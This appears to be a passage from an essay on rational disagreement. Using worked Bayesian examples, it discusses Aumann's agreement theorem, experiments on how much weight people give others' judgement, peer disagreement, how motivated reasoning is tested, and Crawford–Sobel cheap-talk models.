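In Lederman's examples, people share a prior and update by Bayes' rule, but lack common knowledge of one item on this list. In one example, six states are equally likely, and Bob and Carly each give a probability that the true state is in {1,6}. Bob learns only whether the state is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, and Carly learns only whether it is in {1,2} or {3,4,5,6}. The true state is 1, so Bob says 1/3 and Carly says 1/2. If Bob were sure that Carly always follows Bayes' rule, he could rule out state 3, where she would have said 1/4, and he would move to 1/2.

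But suppose Carly is biased towards state 6. Whenever she learns that the state is 3, 4, 5 or 6, she gives state 6 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4. She would then say 1/2 in every state, so Bob learns nothing from her answer and rightly stays at 1/3. Carly learns nothing from Bob either, since he would say 1/3 in every state. Neither has made a mistake in state 1, because Carly's bias doesn't affect her judgement there. The bias still causes them to disagree, but only because Bob cannot rule out state 3, where it would affect her judgement.

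The other items can fail in similar ways. Two people may know that they share a prior without knowing which one it is. Lederman, for example, is not certain whether the uniquely rational prior assigns a claim about spacetime a probability below one half, and thinks that anyone who was certain would be overconfident.

Lederman gives a case where the requirement about knowing what one knows fails. Clarisse looks at one of six rectangles from too far away to notice differences of less than 0.6 centimetres. If it measures 10 by 10, she can narrow it down to two, that one and the one measuring 10.5 by 10.5. If it measures 10.5 by 10.5, she can narrow it down only to four. So in the first case she does not know that she has narrowed it down to two, and she cannot use that fact to work out which it is. Whichever rectangle she sees, she puts the probability that it is one of the four most extreme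 at 1/2. Walter, who sees nothing, puts it at 4/6, and each knows the other's figure.

A common reason to doubt someone's judgement is that they might feel certain of something false. Suppose Ruth tells Sam she is certain that the railway's tunnels are unfinished, and Sam thinks she might feel certain even if they were finished. He can reasonably stay less sure than she is, even though she is right and he believes nothing false.

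Lederman admits the examples with only a few states feel artificial. Carly's faulty answer has to match her correct one exactly, or Bob would learn something from it. Real doubts about another person usually reduce how much one can learn from them without eliminating it.

### How much difference a small doubt makes

Mary's 10 percent doubt about John's report on the age of the car barely affected her estimate. That 10 percent was her doubt after she had heard him. Being contradicted can increase the doubt, sometimes enormously.

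The blog post *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* describes a coin toss after which Bob and Carly each consult a private detector that is right 99 percent of the time. Bob's indicates heads and Carly's indicates tails. If they trusted each other completely, both would assign heads a 50 percent chance. But each is sure of their own rationality and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is irrational and would have given the same answer however the coin had landed. After seeing his own detector's result, Bob can weigh four possibilities.

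| Possibility | Probability, together with Carly saying "tails" |
|---|---|
| Carly is rational, coin is heads | 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0079 |
| Carly is rational, coin is tails | 0.80 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0079 |
| Carly is irrational, coin is heads | 0.20 × 0.99 = 0.1980 |
| Carly is irrational, coin is tails | 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.0020 |

These add up to 0.2158. Bob's probability that the coin landed tails is now (0.0079 + 0.0020)/0.2158, or 4.6 percent, up from 1 percent. His probability that Carly is irrational has risen from 20 percent to about 93 percent. Carly reasons the same way about him. If each expects the other to keep saying the same thing whether or not the other is rational, further talk changes nothing.

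The post assumes that Carly would always say tails if she were irrational, which is rather unfair to her. In the next table, a worthless report is instead equally likely to be heads or tails, and the accuracy of the detectors varies.

| Accuracy of each detector | Each person's doubt about the other after they disagree | Bob's probability of heads | Carly's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
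| 99% | 86% | 92% | 8% |
| 90% | 41% | 66% | 34% |
| 70% | 23% | 55% | 45% |

Two sound people with poor detectors often get different answers, so disagreement gives them little reason to suspect each other, and their views end up close together. If their detectors are excellent, sound people almost never disagree, so each concludes from a disagreement that the other is unsound. A modest doubt about each other's soundness can therefore keep people furthest apart on the questions they usually get right.

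The example is weak because neither person doubts themselves. If Bob gave himself the same 20 percent chance of being irrational, his position and Carly's would be symmetrical and he would say 50 percent. A reader of the post asks why people's estimates of one another's trustworthiness shouldn't converge too. So Bob's doubt about Carly excuses him only if it exceeds his doubt about himself and he has evidence for the difference, rather than just a prior that favours himself.

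### An experiment in which people could learn from each other

In *Diverging Opinions* (2012), the economists Andreoni and Mylovanov tested whether people give others' judgement enough weight when they have no obvious reason to think their own is better. They first got honest people to disagree by making the answer depend on two facts.

Their example is a country deciding whether to support an uprising against a foreign dictator. Some citizens see the dictator as fairly friendly and others see him as hostile. News then arrives about the rebels, and everyone interprets it the same way. If the rebels turn out to be moderately friendly, citizens increasingly agree about that, but those with a low opinion of the dictator become surer that the country should help the rebels, while those with a higher opinion of him become surer that it should not.

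In the laboratory, subjects saw four urns on a computer screen, each with two compartments. One compartment held red and green balls in a ratio of three to one or one to three, and the other held white and black balls in the same ratios. Group 1 contained the urn that was mostly green and mostly white and the urn that was mostly red and mostly black. Group 2 contained the other two urns. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and subjects had to bet on which group it came from.

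Each subject first saw one private draw from the red and green compartment. That draw alone gave no information about the group, so everyone should still have given group 1 a probability of 50 percent. Everyone in the session then saw 14 public draws. In half of the sets, these came only from the white and black compartment. If they made it clear that the urn was mostly black, a subject who had privately seen a red ball should have given group 1 a probability of 75 percent, and one who had seen a green ball should have given it 25 percent. In the other half, the public draws came from both compartments, so they would eventually outweigh any private draw.

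Subjects bet after every draw. They could place up to nine bets on each group, and a winning bet earned 10 points. They gave up one point for the first bet on a group, two for the second, and so on, so the best strategy was to place about six bets on a group with a probability of 65 percent and three on the other. The subjects were 48 undergraduates, in eight sessions of six, and each session had three sets.

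Over the first 15 rounds, opinions moved roughly as the theory predicts. Disagreement became more common when the public draws came from one compartment and less common when they came from both. Before the 16th and last round, the experimenters revealed the total number of bets the six subjects had placed on each group, and everyone bet again. If the subjects were rational and this was common knowledge, the totals gave them enough information to agree.

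Disagreement remained in 9 of the 24 sets. In 16 of 144 individual decisions, a subject went against the group that had attracted most of the earlier bets. This became more common with practice, rising from two cases in the first set to nine in the third. Andreoni and Mylovanov estimated how closely each person's final bets followed their own earlier bets and those of the other five. Each earlier bet should have counted equally, whoever made it. But people gave their own bets a weight of 0.039 and the others' bets a weight of 0.015, so they weighted their own information more than twice as heavily.

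A minority of subjects accounted for most of this. In the first round, when nobody had any reason to prefer either group, about 20 percent of subjects clearly favoured one anyway. In the last round, these subjects gave their own earlier bets more than ten times as much weight as the others' (0.074 against 0.007). Subjects who had bet correctly in the first round gave their own bets about 50 percent more weight (0.028 against 0.019), but this difference was not statistically significant.

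Andreoni and Mylovanov suggest that people are too sceptical about how well others make decisions. In their experiment, disagreement disappeared when the experimenters supplied the decisive evidence directly as coloured balls, but persisted when subjects had to infer it from other people's bets. However, a running total of bets is also harder to interpret than a ball, and some subjects may have ignored it because they couldn't tell what it meant.

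A fifth of the subjects were making mistakes, and anyone who suspected this also had reason to discount the totals a little. But the subjects who discounted them most had themselves made mistakes at the start, and most bets were on the right group in 21 of the 24 sets.

### Whether people distrust each other too much

Judging whether distrust is excessive requires comparing it with how reliable other people actually are, mistakes included. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) made this comparison using combined data from 13 experiments in which people guessed which of two states was true, based on a private clue and the guesses of earlier participants. To guess correctly as often as possible, participants should abandon their own clue as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right, given everything they have seen. The average participant did so only when the odds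 that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1.

The true figure is probably lower. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object that Weizsäcker estimated from the data quantities the participants already knew, such as how reliable the clues were. Sampling error in those estimates can make rational people look biased. Using the true values and a slightly different set of more than 30,000 decisions, they find that the turning point comes when a person's clue has a 61 percent chance of being wrong, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. When participants should have gone against their own clue, they did so 60 percent of the time, and they earned 87 percent of what the best choices would have brought them.

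So people do give others too little credit, but the average error is moderate. The comparison was also easy in the experiments because participants knew how good everybody's clues were, whereas Ruth and Sam have no such figures for each other.

### Whether one may stand firm against an equal

An epistemic peer is someone a person considers as good as themselves at judging a question. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that when peers disagree, each should give the other's conclusion the same weight as their own. Suppose two friends watch a close horse race, and one sees horse A win while the other sees horse B win. If the first could reasonably be 70 percent confident of being right, then after ten such disagreements that friend could conclude that they had probably been right about seven times and were the better judge, without ever learning which horses had won. Elga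 finds this absurd. David Christensen reaches a similar conclusion about two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers.

Elga acknowledges that the equal weight view seems too demanding. Most people who care about politics or philosophy know of opponents who seem as able as they are, so they would apparently have to give up most of their convictions. Someone with 99 peers would have to count their own careful thought as one opinion in a hundred. Elga denies that the view requires people to suspend judgement so widely. One could reply that few of one's opponents are peers, but one would need better evidence for this than the fact that they disagree.

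Philosophers also disagree about the equal weight view itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who believes the view would therefore have to become less confident in it. This makes the view hard to hold firmly, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

Thomas Kelly accepts that peers should sometimes meet in the middle. In an example from Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, two people have equally reliable thermometers, one reading 68 degrees and the other 72, and neither may favour their own. But the readings are all the evidence those two have. Two jurors have heard the whole trial as well as each other's verdicts, and Kelly thinks that what they should believe depends on all of it. If the testimony strongly supports an acquittal, the juror who saw this should not move as far as the one who missed it. (If the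 evidence permits more than one opinion, as permissivists think, both jurors may be able to stand firm.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, likewise rejects what he calls the modesty argument, the claim that people who disagree about a fact should each move towards the other's opinion. He thinks the better reasoner doesn't have to change their mind.

Suppose that when Ruth and Sam give opposite answers to a question, Ruth is right 80 percent of the time. If both move to 50 percent, each has an expected squared error of 0.25. If Ruth instead gives her own answer a probability of 80 percent, her expected error falls to 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16, so moving to 50 percent would make her less accurate. But if Sam also thinks he is the better reasoner and gives his own answer 80 percent, his expected error rises to 0.52. Their average is then 0.34, which is worse than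 if both had moved to 50 percent.

The exemption is therefore real, but people cannot tell by introspection whether it applies to them. Ruth and Sam each find their own reasoning convincing, and each of Kelly's jurors believes that they are the one who understood the testimony. An onlooker can use Kelly's rule only after studying the evidence. The onlooker may then be able to tell who is right, but does so by relying on the evidence and learns little from the disagreement itself.

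### Evidence from outside the dispute

A person must be able to recognise good grounds for distrust without first deciding who is right. Elga mentions a weather forecaster who is well informed but plainly drunk. Anyone can see that her forecast deserves less weight, whatever they expect the weather to do. Hanson's wife had a similar reason to doubt his judgement when she told him he was snoring, because he had been asleep.

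It helps to ask whom each party distrusts, because they may respect each other's judgement and disagree about a third person. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* takes an example from a probability textbook, in which two television viewers both think a drug is 90 percent likely to be safe. A man then announces that it is dangerous. One viewer thinks he would hardly ever say so if the drug were safe, and drops to 8 percent. The other thinks he would almost certainly say so either way, and stays at 90. Each could be reasoning faultlessly and know that the other is too. They would make more progress by looking up the man's earlier announcements than by arguing about the drug.

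The best evidence about the parties is usually their track record on similar questions. Only the questions on which they disagreed show who is more reliable, because on the others they were both right or both wrong. Suppose Ruth was right in eight of ten earlier disagreements with Sam. That record is about seven times more probable if she tends to be right in 80 percent of their disagreements than if the two are equally good. If she was right in 16 of 20, it is about 47 times more probable. Somebody other than Ruth or Sam should collect the cases, since both are likely to remember their successes better than their failures. Ruth and Sam should also have committed to their answers before the outcome was known.

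If the parties have no such record, one can give them both a problem from the same field with a known answer. The first round of Andreoni and Mylovanov's experiment happened to be a test of this kind, because it had one correct response. The people who got it wrong later paid almost no attention to anyone else. A wrong answer gives the other party a reason for distrust that doesn't depend on the disputed question, though it doesn't refute the person's opinion on that question.

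Kelly notes that track records are much easier to find for weather forecasting than for metaphysics. Most disputes fall between the two. Ruth's record on earlier railway openings is good evidence about her judgement of this one, but weaker evidence about her judgement of whether the railway will revive the towns along its route, because few people have checked forecasts of that kind.

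## Telling motivated reasoning from honest updating

If neither Ruth nor Sam has good reason to distrust the other's judgement, one of them may be engaging in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Cowen and Hanson's charge of dishonesty relies on something like this, since they accept that people mostly believe what they say.

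The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in the 1970s that evolution might favour self-deception because people who believe their own falsehoods are harder to catch lying. The philosopher Alfred Mele explains how people could deceive themselves without intending to. In his account, people have deceived themselves if their belief is false, the evidence they have favours the opposite, and they hold the belief because a wish biased how they treated that evidence. People might reason this way without becoming more persuasive, so evidence of biased reasoning is not by itself evidence for Trivers's explanation.

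Motivated reasoning also differs from confirmation bias, in which people give evidence more weight because it fits what they already believe. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, in motivated reasoning a separate goal shapes both people's existing beliefs and how they read new evidence, so the link between the two is spurious.

### Why the final opinion is not enough

Suppose Sam owns shares in the railway company and therefore hopes the line will open on time. He and Ruth both start out 50 percent confident that it will. An engineer then reports that the tunnels are behind schedule. Ruth thinks the report is four times as likely if the line will be late, so she drops to 20 percent, while Sam stays at 50.

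The economist Michael Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, describes motivated reasoners as people who act as if their wish were an extra piece of evidence. In terms of odds,

final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × pull of the wish.

Someone who sees only that Sam ended at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, cannot tell how he got there. The odds could be 1 × 1/4 × 4, if his wish cancelled out the report. They could be 1 × 1 × 1, if he honestly thinks that this engineer reports delays whatever the state of the tunnels. Or they could be 4 × 1/4 × 1, if he was really at 80 percent before he read the report.

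Asking Sam what he thinks of the engineer helps less than one might expect, because his wish may have influenced that opinion too. The political scientist Andrew Little models this problem in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*. People's beliefs about a politician they favour depend on their beliefs about the newspapers that cover that politician. A supporter who wrongly decides that the newspapers are biased can then draw conclusions from their reports that are reasonable given that belief.

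### The death-penalty experiment

A 1979 study by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper became the standard evidence that people twist facts to suit their opinions. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. The experimenters varied which research method went with which result. Students rated the studies and reported how their own beliefs had changed, on scales from −8 to 8.

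| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing was the study that found none? | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in belief that the death penalty deters, after both | +1.4 | −1.8 |

Even a Bayesian would rate the two studies unequally, because a surprising result is a reason to suspect the method. Suppose half of all studies are sound and get the right answer, while the other half are worthless and equally likely to come out either way. A supporter who is 80 percent sure of deterrence should then give a study that finds it a 62 percent chance of being sound, and a study that finds none a 29 percent chance. In this simple model, though, the two studies cancel out, and the supporter should end up back at 80 percent. The two sides' movement apart is therefore harder to excuse than their unequal ratings.

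Polarisation is also less well established. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people. Supporters said their belief in deterrence had risen by 2.8 points, and opponents said theirs had fallen by 3.5. But these figures, like the original ones, are participants' own accounts of how their views had changed. Guess and Coppock know of no replication that found polarisation by comparing people's earlier and later answers. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded that genuine polarisation happens after people read mixed evidence, but infrequently. Some apparent polarisation is people with no opinion forming a moderate one.

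The original experiment also had no control group. Everyone read the same mixture of studies, so nobody could tell what effect either study had. Guess and Coppock's 118 people belonged to a larger experiment that assigned 686 people at random to different mixtures. According to the *Errata* to their article, each study that found no deterrence lowered supporters' approval of the death penalty by about 0.33 points on a seven-point scale. The other effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but all went in the direction of the evidence. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), they report the same general pattern for gun control, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122, and for the minimum wage. On average, unwelcome evidence did not push people in the opposite direction, though they may still have moved less than they should have.

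### How the same evidence can rationally drive people apart

Even real polarisation would not prove bias. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which, with probabilities attached. In their model of the death-penalty experiment, a study's result depends on whether the death penalty deters murder and on what most experts believe, because researchers tend to find what they expect. A study gets the correct answer 90 percent of the time if the experts are right, but only 50 percent of the time if they are wrong, because the researchers' expectations then favour the wrong answer.

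Alice is 80 percent sure that the death penalty deters murder and 80 percent sure that most experts think it does not. Bob holds the opposite view on both points. They then read one study that finds deterrence and one that does not.

| Does it deter? | Do most experts think so? | Chance of these two results | Alice before | Alice after | Bob before | Bob after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 16% | 7% | 16% | 7% |
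| Yes | No | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 64% | 80% | 4% | 5% |
| No | Yes | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 4% | 5% | 64% | 80% |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 16% | 7% | 16% | 7% |

Conflicting results are more probable when the experts are wrong, so both Alice and Bob become more confident that the experts are wrong. Each thought that the experts disagreed with them, so Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 80 to 88 percent and Bob's falls from 20 to 12. They agree on every probability in the third column, and neither has made a mistake.

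One could test this explanation by asking people what they think experts believe. If Alice had been 80 percent sure that the experts agreed with her, the same two studies should have lowered her confidence from 80 percent to 69 percent. If a supporter thinks the experts agree with her and still becomes more confident, her increased confidence needs a different justification.

Jern and his co-authors give an example. Suppose the death penalty's effect can be very weak, fairly weak, fairly strong or very strong, and people call it a deterrent if the effect is fairly strong or very strong. One study finds a very weak effect and another finds a very strong one, which makes the two middle possibilities less likely. If Alice was 80 percent confident that the death penalty is a deterrent, and most of that 80 percent was on a very strong effect, her confidence rises to 85 percent. Bob, whose views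 are roughly the reverse, drops from 20 percent to 15.

Jern and colleagues do not claim that the students in 1979 reasoned in either way. Their models also do not account for one finding, that supporters who had already read the favourable study became slightly more confident after reading the unfavourable one. When they assigned random probabilities to networks of a kind that allows polarisation, beliefs moved apart in only 5 to 12 percent of cases. Rational polarisation is thus possible, but it should not be expected whenever two people read the same evidence. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, likewise argue that polarisation is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

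### Polarisation that people can see coming

Alice could not have predicted that she would become more confident, because she did not know that the studies would conflict. The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, thinks such models therefore cannot explain much of real life. Before choosing between Oxford and Harvard, G. A. Cohen could have predicted which way each university would change his mind. The martingale property rules out such predictable changes for rational people in standard Bayesian models.

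Dorst argues that the standard models are wrong about this when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a rational person should be unsure how to respond to it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and then shows Haley a string of letters with gaps. Some English word fits the string if the coin landed heads, as "planet" fits P_A_ET, and no word fits if it landed tails. If Haley finds a word in the few seconds she has to look, she knows the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, she may wonder whether she is missing something obvious.

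Dorst supposes that Haley finds the word half of the time when there is one. A standard Bayesian who finds nothing should give heads a probability of 1/3. The average over all cases is then 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, so her probability does not move in a predictable direction. But Haley may also be sensitive to whether the string looks like a word, even if she cannot be sure that it does. Dorst therefore lets her rational probability for heads depend on the case.

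| Case | How often | Standard Bayesian | Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and Haley finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and Haley misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

In Dorst's model, Haley's opinion is never further from the truth than the standard Bayesian's, and in the second case it is closer. Yet she can predict that her confidence in heads will rise on average. If she did this for many coins, she could expect to become confident that more than half had landed heads, although at the start she considers that no better than an even bet.

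Dorst gave about a hundred people four such tasks. For half, a word existed if the coin landed heads, and for the other half if it landed tails. Average confidence in heads ended at 57.7 percent in the first group and 36.3 percent in the second. Other participants drew marbles from urns, which gave them evidence that was just as lopsided in strength but easy to interpret, and their confidence diverged much less.

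Dorst thinks people search political arguments for flaws the way Haley searches for words. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and judge them weaker. If what people already know makes it easier for them to spot flaws in the other side's arguments, spending longer on those arguments could be a sensible way to look for the truth and still lead them further and further in one direction.

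*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard Bayesian answer to such cases. It argues that Haley learns only whether she found a word, and that if she didn't, her confidence that there is one should go to 1/3. If she has noticed anything else about the string, she should update on that as well. The dispute is over whether she can respond to a clue without being able to tell that she has. In Dorst's model, 2/3 is the rational confidence only when there is a word, so if she could recognise that 2/3 was the right response, she could conclude that the coin had landed heads. Dorst replies that people cannot always tell what it is rational for them to think.

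Dorst acknowledges that although Haley can expect each step to make her more accurate, she can't expect the same of the whole series. If she now considers a claim 50 percent likely but foresees becoming 90 percent confident of it, she must also expect that confidence to be misplaced almost half of the time. The experiment shows that people drift, but not that they drift because they are responding rationally. People who refuse to lower their confidence enough after an unsuccessful search would drift too. Predictable movement in one direction is a reason to suspect Sam, but it has at least one innocent explanation that philosophers take seriously.

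### Experiments that separate wishes from priors

Political psychologists usually test for bias with what Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, call matched information. Two groups evaluate studies that are as alike as possible except for which party the result favours. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand objected in 2020 that many such designs cannot establish what causes differences in how people evaluate the studies. Experimenters can randomly assign the version but not people's prior beliefs, and Democrats and Republicans differ in those as well as in what they want to be true. In the earlier calculation, a difference in priors alone produced the 62 and 29 percent.

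One alternative is to record people's beliefs before and after they receive news, and compare the change with the one Bayes' rule prescribes. The economists David Eil and Justin Rao did this in 2011 with news about people's own intelligence and looks. People responded more to good news than to bad. Thaler lists two other teams who found the same asymmetry and five who did not. People in these experiments react too weakly to news of every kind, which can hide a small difference between their reactions to good and bad news.

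Thaler's own experiment avoids both problems by giving people news from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source. For one question, participants learned that the American murder rate was 54 per million in 2008 and guessed the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They gave the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was greater, or less, than their guess. The message came at random from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. Participants estimated the probability that it came from True News.

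Suppose a Republican has guessed 60 and believes the answer is above 60 with probability 1/2. She should then expect True News and Fake News each to say "greater" half the time. The likelihood ratio is 1 whatever her prior, so she should trust "greater" and "less" equally. If she trusts "greater" more, her prior about the murder rate cannot be the reason, because her guess already reflects it.

Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analysed the answers of 897 people who preferred one party to the other. On nine political topics, they gave messages that suited their party a probability of being true about 9 percentage points higher than messages that suited the other party. The difference was significant on eight of the nine topics and larger for stronger partisans. Messages on neutral topics fell in between. On political topics, people also rated messages from Fake News as more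 likely to be true than messages from True News, by 6 points, because their guesses tended to be wrong in the direction they favoured and Fake News messages pointed further in that direction.

A second experiment in July 2019, with 982 partisans, confirmed the result but found a smaller effect, 7.1 points for questions with the original wording and 3.5 for the others. Among the original topics, the effect was no longer individually significant for Obama and crime, gender, or the media.

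The design depends on people's stated guesses being their real beliefs. A Bayesian who guessed hastily, then thought of more reasons on her party's side when she saw the message, would produce the same pattern. Thaler found no sign that people spent longer on welcome messages, which took them 14.6 seconds on average against 14.8 for unwelcome ones. Some people may also have judged the messages to show support for their party rather than to report what they believed. Thaler answers that people also changed their guesses in their party's direction, which they would not have needed to do if their first guesses had already been partisan. The payment for accuracy is a weaker safeguard, because a person who shifted an answer 4.5 points from their real belief lost only about 0.2 of the 100 points available under the scoring rule.

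A nine-point bias is modest for one message, but such biases could add up. On average, people gave welcome messages about a 62 percent chance of being true and unwelcome ones about 53 percent, so the odds differed by a factor of about 1.45. If two people with opposing wishes moved apart by that factor with each message, five messages could take them from complete agreement to being roughly as far apart as Ruth and Sam. But Thaler notes that precise information limits the distortion, and motivated reasoners who received it would move closer together.

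The test also doesn't show why people are biased. Thaler's participants had nobody to persuade, and his model does not assume that their bias was useful to them. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, come closer to addressing that question. They note that rational and motivated learning often look alike, and they separate the two by changing the order in which people receive information. A Bayesian who learns two facts should reach the same belief whichever comes first. But if the first fact gives someone a stake in the answer, it may distort how they interpret the second. In their first study, they randomize which party's endorsement of a real ballot proposition people see and when they see it.

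The same idea applies to Sam. Suppose he inherits his shares, which gives him no evidence about the tunnels. If he would have believed the engineer's report the day before the inheritance but dismisses it the day after, the shares explain the dismissal better than his prior does. Order can also matter for innocent reasons, since people forget things and lose concentration. A fair test would therefore compare him with people who inherited something else.

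### From an average to an accusation

Thaler's result makes it more likely that a partisan's judgement is slightly biased, but it is weak evidence about any one partisan. Each person judged about nine political messages, and the published margin of error implies that individual answers varied by roughly 25 points for reasons other than bias. An unbiased person would therefore show a gap of nine points or more about three times in ten by chance. Someone with exactly the average bias would show it half the time, so such a gap is less than twice as likely to come from that person as from an unbiased one. A person would have to judge more than a hundred messages before a nine-point gap was twice its margin of error.

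Guess and Coppock point out a deeper obstacle. The effect of a message on Sam is the difference between what he believes after seeing it and what he would have believed otherwise, and nobody can observe both. An average can also conceal some people who are not biased at all and others who are badly biased.

Average results don't favour the accuser either. Thaler found motivated reasoning among supporters of both parties, and apart from partisanship, its size varied little with characteristics such as age, education or income. If Ruth cites his experiment as a reason to think Sam is biased, Sam has an equally good reason to suspect her, unless only one of them has a stake in the answer. Sam's shares give him a stake, but many shareholders judge their own companies correctly.

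To support the charge, Ruth needs to compare Sam's reaction to the report with his own earlier prediction. Before he sees the engineer's conclusion, she could show him how the engineer inspected the tunnels and ask what he would believe if the report found a delay, and if it found none. Suppose he says 20 percent and 80 percent. If the report then finds a delay and he stays at 50, complaining about the method, he has broken his own standard. He cannot excuse this by saying that the surprising result made him doubt the method, because he should have allowed for that when he said 20 percent. Learning something new in the meantime would be a valid excuse, so Ruth should ask whether he has.

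One failure of this kind could be a slip. It would be stronger evidence of motivated reasoning if Sam repeatedly discounted reports that threatened his shares and readily accepted equally good ones that did not. The best evidence comes from cases where his wish conflicts with his prior. If he has always expected railways to run late, but keeps finding fault with reports of delays on the one line he has invested in, his prior cannot explain this.

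## Testing whether stated opinions are sincere and goals are shared

The tests for motivated reasoning depend on Sam saying what he believes. Suppose he tells a public meeting that the railway has a 70 percent chance of opening on time, while Ruth says 30. He may privately agree with her and say 70 to stop the railway's lenders from pulling out. He may have no real estimate and say 70 because he supports the party building the line, as a football fan says their team will win. Or he and Ruth may expect the same delay and argue about the date only because he wants a railway and she wanted a hospital instead.

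Disagreements caused by lying, cheering for a side, or having different goals sound alike to an audience. A lie meant for lenders, for example, should stop when no lender is listening, and even a small reward for accuracy may stop someone from cheering for a side. A disagreement caused by different goals would persist after both changes.

### Why choices do not separate beliefs from values

Watching what Ruth and Sam do, rather than relying on what they say, isn't enough to show what they believe, because choices depend on values as well as beliefs, as with Ruth's flood insurance. If Sam sells his car because the train is coming, he may think the line has a 70 percent chance of opening on time and care equally about the benefit if it does and the loss if it doesn't. He would have just as much reason to sell if he put the chance at 50 percent but cared 7/3 times as much about the benefit as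 about the loss.

A choice between prizes that have nothing to do with travel is more informative. Suppose Sam can choose between $10 if the line opens on time and $10 if he draws a red ball from a bag of 60 red and 40 white. If he takes the railway prize, he seems to think the chance of an on-time opening is above 60 percent. But this assumes that $10 is worth as much to him if the line is late as if it is on time. If a delay would ruin him, he would value the money more after a delay, and his choice would understate his confidence. Offering him more prizes of this kind cannot test the assumption, because thinking an on-time opening less likely would affect his choices in the same way as valuing the money less if the line opened on time. The assumption is reasonable only for people with little at stake.

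An easier way to test whether two people share a goal is often to ask what each would want if they knew the facts. Suppose the government must decide whether to finish the line. If Ruth and Sam would both finish it if they were certain it would open on time, and both abandon it if they were certain it would be late, they are arguing about the date. If Sam would finish it either way and Ruth would abandon it either way, no evidence about the date could resolve their disagreement.

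### How different goals limit what people can tell each other

Different goals can also keep people from reaching the same beliefs. In the Crawford–Sobel model, introduced in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), an adviser knows something that a listener needs to know before acting, but the two want slightly different actions. The adviser faces no direct penalty for any message, and the listener cannot check what the adviser says.

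Suppose an engineer knows exactly how late a railway will open, and a manager has to decide how long to run replacement buses. The manager considers every delay from 0 to 20 months equally likely. The manager wants the buses to stop when the line opens, and the engineer wants them to run one month longer. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between when the buses stop and when that person wants them to stop. As a fraction of the 20-month range, the engineer's bias, b, is 0.05.

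If the manager believed the engineer's figures, the engineer would add a month to them. The manager would expect this and subtract a month, so the engineer would add two, and so on. The manager therefore can't rely on exact figures, but can rely on vaguer statements. Suppose the engineer says only whether the delay is short, medium or long. Each word stands for a range of delays, and the manager's best response is to run the buses until the midpoint of that range.

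The engineer will use the words as intended only if, at the boundary between two ranges, both words lead to equally good results for the engineer. The engineer's ideal there is the boundary plus b, so that point must lie halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the shortest has length d, their lengths add up to

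N × d + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since d must be greater than zero, N has to satisfy

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Dean (2017) derives an equivalent condition in *Cheap Talk*, written for a game theory course. With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the engineer can use at most three.

| The engineer's word | Actual delay | How long the manager runs the buses |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 to 2.7 months | 1.3 months |
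| Medium | 2.7 to 9.3 months | 6 months |
| Long | 9.3 to 20 months | 14.7 months |

Suppose the delay will be ten months. The engineer says "long", and the manager now thinks there is a 75 percent chance that it will exceed a year, though the engineer knows that it won't. They had a common prior, both reason perfectly, and each understands what the other is doing. The engineer hasn't lied, since both know that "long" means more than 9.3 months. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply because the manager never learns the engineer's actual opinion. The manager couldn't trust the engineer to add "but only ten months", because an engineer who knew that the delay was nine months would want to say the same, to get more than six months of buses.

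The engineer and the manager want actions only one month apart, but the manager's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about two and a half months, so the remaining disagreement is larger than the conflict that causes it. Both would be better off if the manager could trust exact figures. A bias of 0.01, or about six days, would allow seven different messages. With a bias of at least 0.25, or five months, nothing the engineer said would be informative. Dean adds that communication can fail completely however small the bias is, because an adviser whom nobody listens to has no reason to choose words carefully.

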